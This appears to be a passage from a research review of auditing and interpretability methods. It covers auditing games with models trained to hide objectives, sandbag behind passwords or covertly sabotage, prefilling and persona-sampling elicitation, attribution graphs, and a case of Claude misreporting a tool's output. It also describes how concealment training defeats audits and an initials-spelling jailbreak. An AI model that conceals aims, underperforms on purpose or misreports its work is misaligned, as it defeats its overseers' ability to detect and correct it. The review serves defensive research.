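The researchers held back the other five preferences, which the model had encountered only in the documents. If it also acted on these, it had learned to pursue whatever reward models rate highly rather than 47 separate habits. The model's behavior on these five is therefore the main evidence that it has an objective.

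Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained. Three had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective using methods that included SAEs, searches of the training data, and prompts meant to make the model reveal it. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find the objective. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, the game does not show how much the interpretability tools contributed.

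Some black-box methods also produced evidence. In user persona sampling, the investigator has the model write the user's next message, on the theory that it learned to conceal information only when writing as the assistant. In third-person sampling, the model continues a text about an assistant with strange habits, starting from words such as "The root cause of these behaviors is that". User persona sampling revealed information about reward-model biases in 1.2 per cent of samples, and third-person sampling did so in 11.4 per cent. If samples are independent, the chance of at least one revealing text in 50 is about 45 per cent with the first method and over 99 per cent with the second. The investigator would still have to recognise the revealing text among dozens of plausible but false explanations.

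Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model on the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. They used the same invented documents but replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The rebuilt model also exploited the held-out preferences. A version trained only on the good answers was less likely to do so. They then used an automated questioner to get confessions from the model, and trained the model to prefer answers that concealed its aim.

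After that training, both sampling tricks almost completely stopped working. The researchers then used an existing SAE that had not been trained on the invented documents. They added up each feature's activation at the token that opens the assistant's turn, over all the prompts in their training set, and examined the top 20 features. One of these responded to the invented documents, and also when the model gave a country's population in brackets, used needless decimal places, recommended a film or urged the user to vote. In the original Llama model, it had responded mostly to chemistry and other technical text.

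The feature connects habits that look unrelated, which is the evidence an investigator needs to infer an objective from them. However, the researchers knew what they were looking for and did not run an auditing game, so they could not tell whether a blind team would have noticed the feature. A team that looked up its usual meaning would have read that it concerned chemistry.

### Agents in place of human teams

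Human auditors can play a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built an investigator agent that chats with the model, searches its training data and uses interpretability tools. Anthropic reports that a single agent won 13 per cent of runs of the reward-model game under realistic conditions, and often lost because it fixed on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42 per cent.

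If a single run succeeds 13 per cent of the time, pooling ten independent runs would yield at least one success about 75 per cent of the time, but something still has to pick out the correct report from the wrong ones. The developers also tuned the agents on the same game they used for the final test. They took precautions against overfitting, but warned that the results might still be unrepresentative.

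Winning depended on interpretability tools and searches of the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, however, describe a limitation of the SAEs. Agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the model's own training data, including the invented Oxford documents, but failed with one trained on text without them. The SAE may therefore have been an indirect way of searching for the incriminating documents, which an auditor who already has them can search directly. An SAE may also miss any concept that is rare in its training text, or that the model worked out by combining many documents.

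### The test of natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed this advantage when they tested natural language autoencoders (NLAs) on the reward-model game. They trained an NLA and an SAE on general text only and gave them to an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it did not know about the original game. A run counted as a win only if the agent's report went beyond listing the odd habits and established that the model knew of its biases as a documented phenomenon.

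According to Anthropic's summary for general readers, agents with an NLA but no access to the training data found the root cause in 12 to 15 per cent of runs. Without an NLA, the rate was under 3 per cent, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, read the NLA's descriptions across the answer, and found one that attributed the behaviour to known biases of reward models. These descriptions appeared most often at the token that opens the assistant's turn.

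The SAE did not reliably help in any configuration. It had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of a reward-model bias. NLAs did not significantly increase the number of habits that agents found, so their contribution was to connect a habit to its cause, the step from evidence to hypothesis where other tools usually fail.

Three details of the experiment make the result weaker evidence of how real audits would go. The researchers placed the NLA just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had already located features for reward-model biases. An NLA two-thirds of the way through, the depth they chose for their main Claude NLAs, named particular habits but never the reward model. An auditor without that prior knowledge could easily have picked the wrong layer. The half of the NLA that writes descriptions also started as a copy of the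 model under study, so its weights already contained what the model had learned from the invented documents. Auditors of a real model could do the same, but the NLA may partly have been repeating its own knowledge rather than reading the activation. Finally, the researchers broadened the rule for a win because the rule from the earlier agent study gave too little credit to evidence from the model's internals. They checked the new rule against 22 reports they had graded by hand.

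Agents that could search only the early training text, which contained the invented documents, often searched for "reward model" and found the fictitious paper almost at once. NLAs gave them no benefit. Agents with access to all the training data did worse, because they expected misbehaviour to come from the later stages of training and mostly searched there. NLAs raised the success rate of these agents. An accidental objective is unlikely to come with a document that names it, so the runs with training data are weaker evidence about real audits than the runs without it.

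### Competition from black-box methods

Simple prompting tricks can sometimes reveal as much as tools that read activations. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information and deny having it. One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. Another follows an encoded instruction in the prompt. The third has learned that its user is a woman, or in other versions a man, and answers accordingly.

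A small language model acted as the auditor and guessed the secret, with or without a tool's output. It knew in advance what kind of secret to look for, so the task was easier than finding an unknown objective. The best method in general was prefilling, which means writing the opening of the audited model's answer, for example "My secret is:", and letting the model continue. Prefilling and user persona sampling gave the auditor success rates above 90 per cent for the encoded instruction and the user's gender.

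SAEs and the logit lens also helped, but less than prefilling. The logit lens applies the model's final prediction step to a middle layer to see which words it favours there. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without retrieving the secret, in which case the secret can't be read from its activations. No method worked well on direct questions about the secret word. Prefilling worked better when the researchers asked for the word in another language, because training had suppressed only the English word.

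Sheshadri and colleagues compared black-box and white-box tools on a much larger scale in AuditBench. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictitious assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version quietly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, one gives only positive feedback to people who say they are Anthropic researchers, and one hides weaknesses in the reward functions it writes. The researchers taught each behaviour through either 6,000 conversations, half of which displayed it, or 40,000 documents describing tests in which the assistant had displayed it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either examples of replies that kept the behaviour secret or those examples plus confessions to avoid. Combining the behaviours with both teaching methods and both kinds of concealment training produced 56 models.

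The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the audited model in all 13 configurations and had one extra tool in 12 of them. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. Each configuration was run 16 times on each audited model, for about 11,600 runs in total.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. In that tool, a helper model writes many varied openings, the audited model continues them as raw text outside the chat format, and the agent receives all the results. With the same kind of helper, user persona sampling reached 53.2 per cent and prefilling reached 51.6 per cent. Without the helper, the three methods scored between 34.5 and 35.0 per cent, no better than chat alone.

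The five white-box tools were SAEs, the logit lens, activation oracles and two forms of steering. Their average effect depended on the model's training:

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Average effect of white-box tools, compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Discreet replies only | Up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Discreet replies only | Almost none |
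| Documents | Confessions as examples to avoid | Down 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Confessions as examples to avoid | Down 3.8 points |

White-box tools therefore helped on the models that were easiest to interrogate and slightly hurt on the hardest. On the easiest models, text completion with the helper succeeded in 86.6 per cent of runs. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger concealment training, no tool of any kind beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

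Some tools succeeded on individual models in ways the averages don't show. One model that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs. It found it in 8 runs with an SAE, which surfaced features for AI governance and criticism of government, and in 14 with an activation oracle. Prefilling and text completion with a helper each led to 15 successful runs. For the model that flatters Anthropic researchers, no white-box tool helped. User persona sampling worked because the model wrote user turns in which the user claimed to work at Anthropic.

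### Why good evidence did not always help

Some AuditBench tools produced accurate evidence when tested separately but didn't improve the agent's results. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

Agents used some tools badly or too little. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, the agent never tried it. When agents used prefilling, they often supplied opening words that the model would probably have written anyway.

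Other tools misled agents. Agents that read summaries from an automated testing program called Petri questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Steering a model towards honesty lowered performance more, cutting the overall success rate to 22.3 per cent. The steered models often admitted to misconduct they had not learned, and the agents pursued these false confessions.

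Agents also struggled to get from evidence to a hypothesis, as with the model that cheated on programming problems. They had the same difficulty with black-box evidence. The Petri summaries of one model described its enthusiasm rising during a conversation, which was the planted behaviour, but the agents interpreted it as flattery.

These results depend on both the tool and the investigator. Claude Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. The scoring was also generous, because an agent won if one of its ten guesses was right. Since every model had something to find, the benchmark does not show how often an investigator would accuse a harmless model. It also does not show whether an investigator could tell which of its guesses was right.

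### An audit that included harmless models

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which they define as a model concealing its true abilities, for example by doing badly on purpose when a test measures a dangerous skill. A red team prepared five models, some of which did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a kind of password. A blue team had to identify them. It knew what type of fault to look for, so the game tested recognition more than discovery. To win, the blue team had to assign at least 90 per cent probability to every sandbagger and at most 50 per cent to every harmless model, so a false accusation meant losing. It also had to support each accusation with evidence that a referee could follow.

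The red team gave some models harmless quirks to confuse the blue team. In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and run linear probes for deception. In the second, it had 80 more hours and could also train the models. The table shows the blue team's estimated probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | Before training access | With training access |
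|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger that imitated a weaker model on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking challenges only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, with too many double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, with occasional switches of language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless copy of a small model, with added layers that did nothing | 95% | 95% |

The blue team judged one model correctly before it got training access and two correctly afterwards. At the end of the opening phase, it wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was a sandbagger. Yew was a copy of the blue team's trusted reference model. The team expected Yew to be more capable, so it mistook Yew's ordinary weakness for deceit.

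The probes had given the right answer about Cedar. Its scores were high on many tests, both in absolute terms and compared with the trusted model, and more consistently so than any other model's. The blue team could not confirm the answer and did not rely on the probes, because it couldn't establish what they had learned to detect. The probes also fired on Baobab's double negatives, which the red team had added to trigger them. Maple's scores looked high against a small set of ordinary conversations, but the researchers found after the game that the effect disappeared with a larger and more varied set.

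Training did more than any other method to expose Cedar. When the blue team fine-tuned it on a single correct answer to a test question, its scores rose sharply. Similar training would have raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by about 35 percentage points, but the team ran out of time. Some harmless models also improved after this training, in one case by ten points, so a higher score did not prove sandbagging.

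After the game, the researchers examined the two sandbaggers with an existing SAE. They found prominent features for programming errors, hedging and refusal, which would have looked suspicious. But on the same tests, the top feature in the unmodified Llama model was described as the refusal of an unethical request, although that model had refused nothing. Taylor and colleagues remained divided on whether SAEs would have helped the blue team. They could not estimate error rates for any method because they had one blue team and ten models, including those from a practice game.

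### From planted flaws to accidental ones

Someone who cites these games as a reason to trust audits of production models relies on an argument with several premises:

1. Investigators with a certain tool find planted objectives at a certain rate.
2. Planted objectives resemble accidental ones in whatever makes them easy or hard to find.
3. Auditors of a real model would use the tool as well as the investigators in the games did, and would recognise the right answer without a grader.
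4. The tool would therefore find an accidental objective at about the same rate.

The games support the opening premise, although the rate depends on the investigator, the available data and the training of the target. The premise about auditors is doubtful on present evidence. Better agents may make fuller use of the tools they have, but the sandbagging game shows that even skilled people may disregard a correct reading for sensible reasons.

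The claim of resemblance matters most, and researchers have now tested it directly. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small models to have one of three harmless quirks: belief in eight false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They taught each quirk in seven ways. Six were variants of the usual practice of fine-tuning a finished model on data about the quirk. For the seventh, which was meant to be more realistic, they altered part of the data for the DPO stage of the model's original training, so that it acquired the quirk along with everything else it learned at that stage.

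They adjusted the training so that the versions of a model showed the quirk about equally often, because a stronger quirk might be easier to detect. They then measured how well activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens revealed the quirk. For activation oracles and steering, a language model that did not know the quirk had to guess it from the tool's output. Readability varied widely with the training method, and the ranking of methods changed from quirk to quirk and from tool to tool. The more realistic training often made the quirk harder to read. They also trained 96 more models on the outputs of quirky ones, and most of the new models were much harder to read than the originals.

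Those experiments used models with about a billion weights and quirks that the models had no reason to conceal, so the size of the effect on a large model is unknown. But other evidence is consistent with its direction. Cywiński and colleagues had found in an earlier draft that white-box tools worked unrealistically well on the secret-word model. They traced this to biased activations, a side effect of narrow training, and the tools' advantage shrank once they mixed in ten unrelated training examples for every relevant one. In AuditBench, the tools' average success rate was 51.3 per cent on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, although each group had the same 14 behaviours. The two sampling tricks that sometimes exposed Anthropic's original reward-model organism failed on the open replication.

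A score from one game therefore reflects the training recipe as well as the tool, and nobody knows which recipe produces flaws most like those that arise by accident. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes extra criteria for judging how realistic a planted flaw is, and reports that they correlate with how auditable the model is. The study used medical question-answering models and did not show that realism itself causes the differences in auditability. It also warns that developers could optimise for the criteria without making the models more realistic.

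Planted flaws may also be *harder* to find than accidental ones. Taylor and colleagues note that their sandbaggers learned directly when to fail, so they never had to reason about it. A model that sandbagged without such training might have to reason about when to fail, and a monitor could catch this in its written reasoning or its activations. But such a model might also resist detection more actively, and the researchers do not claim to know which effect would be larger.

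Researchers can also test the claim on behaviour that nobody planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had an AI agent pick out unexpected behaviour. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. Such experiments give a checkable fact about the cause, even though no one knows the full explanation.

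The researchers then showed another agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, the original transcript and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked it to estimate whether the change would greatly alter the behaviour. Some versions of the agent could also consult activation oracles, an NLA or SAEs, up to five times. None of the tools improved its predictions for either model studied. The tools also didn't help agents built on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they still didn't help after Claude Fable 5 worked overnight to find better prompts and settings for each one.

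The tools changed some of the answers, but the cases where they misled offset the cases where they helped. Their outputs nearly always mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but the NLA's output explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 per cent of the changes that had an effect. This is the same gap between evidence and hypothesis seen with Claude Haiku 4.5, though the investigator here is much stronger.

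This experiment differs from an auditing game because the behaviour was visible in the transcript, no model was hiding an aim, and the agent could not run its own tests. The task concerned the effect of an edit, which is a narrower question than what a model is trying to achieve. But the experiment used the same kinds of tools that had helped in games with planted flaws, and here they did not help. NLAs have had some success with accidental behaviour in a production model. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, they pointed researchers towards faulty training data. That behaviour was also visible, and the model was not concealing a purpose behind it.

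So far, audits close to Anthropic's real procedure have only tested models that don't hide what they do. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person work with an automated auditing agent to examine five models. The pair identified the three that had learned to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag the two harmless ones. Treutlein and colleagues think this suggests an audit would notice if current Claude models were openly trying to sabotage the company. But the three saboteurs were not trained to hide what they did, so the result does not extend to models that do hide it, and an audit that finds nothing gives even less assurance about them.

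### Verdict

The grade for finding a hidden objective is "met in a test setting". Three of four human teams found the objective that researchers had planted in a Claude model, and AI agents found it in a minority of runs. This grade covers only deliberately planted flaws, and audits succeeded less often on models trained more strongly to conceal them. The grade for finding a concealed objective that arose by accident is "not tested", because no published audit has examined a model known to have one.

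How much white-box tools help depends on what else the auditor has. On the reward-model organism, NLAs raised the agent's success rate from under 3 per cent to between 12 and 15 per cent when it had no access to training data, but did not help when it could search the text that contained the planted documents. In AuditBench, the best black-box tool succeeded in 58.0 per cent of runs, more than any white-box tool. White-box tools did better than plain chat on the easiest models and slightly worse on those with the strongest concealment training.

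## Explaining how a model produced one answer

Someone investigating an incident usually needs to know why a model gave one particular answer to one particular prompt, whereas auditors looking for a hidden objective study the model as a whole. The goal is a causal account that names the internal steps that led to the answer. Changing one of those steps should change the answer in the way the account implies.

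### Plausible, faithful and complete accounts

An account is plausible if it makes sense to a reader, faithful if the model really used the steps it names, and complete if it leaves out nothing that mattered. An account can have one of these qualities without the others, even for simple arithmetic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, to add 36 and 59. It answered 95. When they asked how, it described the usual school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

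Some of the model's features represented the sum as roughly 92, while others encoded the rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95. Haiku's own explanation was plausible but unfaithful, because it described a different method. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to write explanations by imitating those in its training data, separately from learning to add.

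Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) tested this account in *Circuit Tracing* by suppressing some of these features. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku confidently answered 98, keeping the tens digit but giving the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. The account is right that the model handles the last digit separately from the rough size of the sum, but it does not fully explain where the last digit comes from.

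### Circuit tracing step by step

In each layer of a language model, attention heads move information between tokens, and then a block of neurons called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each token separately. Circuit tracing, which produced the attribution graphs in both papers, replaces the MLPs with components that are easier to interpret.

The replacement is a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder (SAE), but an SAE rebuilds the activation that it reads, while a transcoder reads the input to an MLP and predicts the MLP's output. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predictions for that layer and all later ones:

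a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_dec^{k→ℓ} a^k

Here x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a^ℓ lists the values of that layer's features, and ŷ^ℓ is the predicted output of the layer's MLP. JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero. Training balances prediction error against sparsity, as it does for an SAE. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active on each token.

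The researchers then build a *local* replacement model for the prompt under study. They hold fixed the original model's attention patterns on that prompt and the constants it used to rescale its activations. At every layer and token, they add an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction. The local model then reproduces the original's output exactly. Because the construction guarantees this match, it is not evidence that the two models work the same way.

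With these parts fixed, features affect one another linearly. The input to a feature t is the sum of contributions from earlier features, prompt tokens and error terms:

h_t = Σ_s a_s w_{s→t}

where a_s is the value of source s and w_{s→t} is its weight on t. Each term of the sum becomes an arrow in the graph. To measure influence along chains of arrows, the researchers take absolute values and scale the arrows into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the influence of every node on every other over all paths is

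B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Suppose an answer gets 80 per cent of its input from one feature and 20 per cent from an error term, and the feature gets 75 per cent of its input from a word in the prompt and 25 per cent from another error term. The word's influence on the answer is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, and the remaining 0.4 comes from the error terms. This 0.6 is the graph's replacement score, the share of influence that researchers can trace back to the prompt through features alone. The completeness score is a more lenient measure. It is the average share of each node's input that does not come from error terms, weighted by the node's influence, and here it would be between 0.75 and 0.8.

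A full graph can have millions of arrows, so researchers keep only the nodes and arrows with the most influence. One graph pruned to 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, while the default setting reduced it to 55 nodes and a score of 0.70. Researchers then group the remaining features that have similar roles, such as all those that respond to the word "digital". Ameisen and colleagues did this by hand because no automatic method they tried was good enough. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique to reduce the manual work.

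The result is a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it by changing the feature groups in that model and observing its answer. Šekrst and Geld explain that this test is stronger than a good reconstruction because a wrong account of what a state does will tend to predict effects that don't appear when someone alters the state. The test still depends partly on the replacement model, because the features that researchers alter come from the transcoder.

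### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a similar sentence. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Together with features for naming a capital, the Texas features activate features that make the model say "Austin". The graph also connects Dallas directly to Austin, so the model uses a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

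Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features before they ran any interventions. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, left the "say a capital" features almost unchanged, and made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made the model give completions that were not capitals.

For the most convincing test, the researchers found the features for California by tracing the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". General damage to the model could easily have stopped it from saying "Austin", but was very unlikely to make it name the capital of the inserted state. The result confirms that the model used an intermediate representation of the state, though it does not establish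 how much the shortcut contributes.

Some of these tests needed larger changes to the features, such as swaps involving places other than US states. In another test, turning a request for an antonym into one for a synonym took six times the features' normal activation, which Lindsey and colleagues call unnatural. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires a faithful account to predict, within a stated tolerance, the effects of interventions that put the model into states its training covered. The Dallas result meets the prediction requirement well, but forcing a feature to several times its usual value may put the model into a state its training did not cover.

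Graphs can also show that a researcher guessed wrong. Lindsey and colleagues expected Haiku to improvise rhymes, choosing the last word of a line only when it got there. Instead they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", before the model had written any of the next line. When they inserted a planned word at the line break in 25 other poems, the model ended its line with that word 70 per cent of the time. They found such planning features in only about half of the poems they examined. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later found similar plans in Claude Opus 4.6 with a natural language autoencoder (NLA). They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the NLA's description and steered the model with the difference, which altered the rhyme about half the time.

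### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and even those show only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The replacement is also far from perfect without the error terms. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer research model with the transcoder, the resulting model chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. They had excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80 per cent confident, so the figure leaves out the easy cases. For Haiku they instead report the average error in predicting MLP outputs, which was 21.7 per cent, compared with about 11.5 per cent for the research model. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a match on 98.7 per cent of tokens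 for a model with 0.6 billion weights, but it used different prompts on a narrower subject, so that figure is not comparable with the 50 per cent.

Ameisen and colleagues also checked how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions in general. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effect of removing the earlier feature. When they made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew quickly over later layers, particularly in the size of the effects. An explanation that covers a few neighbouring steps is therefore more trustworthy than an explanation of a long chain.

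Some answers depend mainly on computations that the method leaves out. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the model chose option B because features had marked it as correct. The graph did not show how the model knew that 1945 was correct, because that step happened in attention, which the method holds fixed. In a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace the source of the refusal.

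A graph also includes only active features, but an answer may depend on a feature being inactive. In one jailbreak, Haiku spelled out a dangerous word from the initials of other words and then began to comply. The graph showed that Haiku did not refuse immediately because it had assembled the word piece by piece without representing its meaning. But the graph could not show why the refusal features stayed inactive after Haiku had written the whole word, so the researchers had to search for candidate features and test them separately.

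Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained person can usually get the overall picture from a good graph in one to two hours, and that validation takes additional time. This is feasible for investigating an incident but not for routine monitoring. Access has improved since Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public version for open models. *CLT-Forge* (2026) describes software that trained a transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on one machine with eight graphics processors. Its graphs for that model and GPT-2 had replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95. Both models are much smaller than Haiku.

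### The tool that returned 492

In 2026 Anthropic used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it, because automated audits had found that the model sometimes misreported what a tool had returned. In one test, a user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model told the user that the answer was 491 and did not mention that the tool had returned 492. According to Anthropic's system card for the model, SAE features for bugs and deception made the researchers suspect intentional deceit.

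The attribution graph suggested a more harmless cause. Features for a number ending in 91 were already active while the model read the question, before it called the tool. Its answer drew on both this earlier result and the tool's 492, but the earlier result had the stronger effect. The NLA readings that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published were consistent with this. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model misreported the answer, not earlier. Both groups of researchers interpreted this as the model registering the discrepancy afterwards, without having planned to mislead. In another check, they let the model write the user's next message, and it produced replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?"

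The agreement is useful because the methods are likely to fail in different ways. An NLA can invent details, while a graph can miss whatever its features don't capture. This case still has weaker support than the Dallas one, because the system card describes no experiment that suppressed the "ends in 91" features to see whether the model would then answer 492. The conclusion that the model had no plan to deceive also rests partly on the absence of readings that show one, and NLAs are known to miss states that a model puts into words. The graph explains why the number 491 came out. It does not explain why the model presented that number as the tool's result and kept quiet about the discrepancy, which was the worrying behaviour.

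### Scoring circuits on benchmarks

Other researchers have tried to score explanations of this kind systematically. They usually look for a circuit, the set of components responsible for a type of answer across many similar prompts. A standard task is to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The usual measure of faithfulness is

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

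where m is the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong answers. To calculate m(circuit), researchers disrupt everything outside the circuit, and for m(empty) they disrupt everything. If the gap is 4 for the full model, 0 with everything disrupted and 3 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 0.75. The score can exceed 1, because a circuit may leave out components that push against the right answer.

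*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports such scores for circuits that kept 5 per cent of the connections in a Llama model with eight billion weights. On four tasks, each circuit scored between 0.60 and 1.06 on the task it was found on. A circuit found on an equal mix of two tasks scored 0.94 on one and 0.78 on the other, compared with 1.06 and 0.74 for circuits found on each task alone. A high score therefore shows that a set of components is enough to produce the answers, but not that the set is a single mechanism.

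The score also depends on how researchers choose the components. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) compares selection methods on 12 combinations of task and model, using models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) presents a method that learns which components matter. It beat the next-best method by 46 to 343 per cent, depending on the model and benchmark. Gains this large suggest that many earlier circuits were far from the best available.

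It is also uncertain whether learned features are the right units for an explanation. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested circuits for subject-verb agreement by keeping only the circuit, and by removing it to see whether the ability disappeared. In some settings, circuits built from the model's own neurons were as small and faithful as those built from learned features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that in the late layers of 13 open transcoders, roughly half or more of all feature activations came from features that closely matched a single neuron.

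Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained transcoders for one layer of Gemma 3 4B from different random starting points and checked which features recurred. In the largest dictionary, which had about a million features, only 22,000 had a close match in another run, and these made up 13.7 per cent of activations. They conclude that only the neuron-like features correspond stably to something in the model. This seems too absolute, because only 10,500 of those 22,000 recurring features matched neurons, compared with 7,600 of 9,800 in the smallest dictionary.

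The strongest neurons alone, with a small trained correction, also predicted the model's output better than transcoders did, but they reconstructed the MLP's output less well. Ameisen and colleagues, who used no such correction, had found neurons worse on both measures. Transcoders did better on narrow concepts. Their best feature for a given two-word phrase really responded to that phrase in 75.6 per cent of cases, while the best neuron almost never did. Another training run might divide the same computation into different features. This does not undermine the Sacramento result, because the original model gave that answer, but a graph's individual nodes deserve less confidence than the effects of changing them.

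### One answer, two routes

The distinction between plausible and faithful accounts matters most when two prompts produce the same text for different reasons, as in a pair of problems that Lindsey and colleagues found. One required Haiku to calculate the square root of 0.64 as an intermediate step. The other required it to calculate the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot do unaided, and multiply the result by 5, after the user claimed to have got 4 by hand. In both cases Haiku wrote 0.8 as if it had done the calculation.

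The graph for the square root showed features that calculated the square root of 64. In the graph for the cosine, the 0.8 came from the user's hint of 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5, so the model had worked backwards from the answer it was supposed to reach. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the response away from 0.8. The graph did not show why the model relied on the hint, because that depended on attention.

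In this case, a black-box test also told the two apart. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the cosine calculation changed to match it, while the square root stayed correct. They had suspected beforehand that the model was using the hint, so the case does not show that graphs would reveal such reasoning to someone with no suspicion. In a third version with no hint, Haiku claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have. The graph contained no sign of a calculation, but the researchers could not rule out that their features had missed one.

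One answer can also come from two routes at once. Lindsey and colleagues traced outputs of the model trained to exploit reward-model biases. Its training provided a partial check on the graphs, because it had directly taught the model to recommend chocolate in recipes, while adding a verse about its own poem was a preference held out from training. When the model suggested chocolate for soup, the strongest paths ran straight from cooking features to "chocolate", and a weaker one ran through the bias features. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables". These features played a larger part in the extra verse, and suppressing them cut the verse's probability from about 48 to 12 per cent. The graphs could therefore separate a trained habit from the wider objective, at least for researchers who knew what the objective was.

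### Verdict

The grade for explaining one output is "partly met". Interventions on a production model confirmed specific steps that researchers had read from attribution graphs, most clearly in the Dallas swap. But the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of prompts, and even those accounts were incomplete. An investigator can use a graph to support the claim that a certain step contributed to an answer if an intervention confirms it, but not the claim that nothing else contributed.

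No published study has compared attribution graphs with black-box methods on the same set of unexplained answers, so the value the graphs add is unmeasured. When asked how it had added two numbers, Haiku gave a wrong account, which the graph corrected. In another case, changing the user's hint was enough to show that the model had reasoned backward from it, without any access to the model's internals.

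## Explaining a recurring behaviour and tracing its cause

Circuit tracing can identify steps behind one answer, but developers often need to know why a model behaves the same way across many prompts. If they find the internal cause, they can monitor for it, and if they can also trace the behaviour back to training, they can correct the training data.

### Correlates, internal causes and causes in the data

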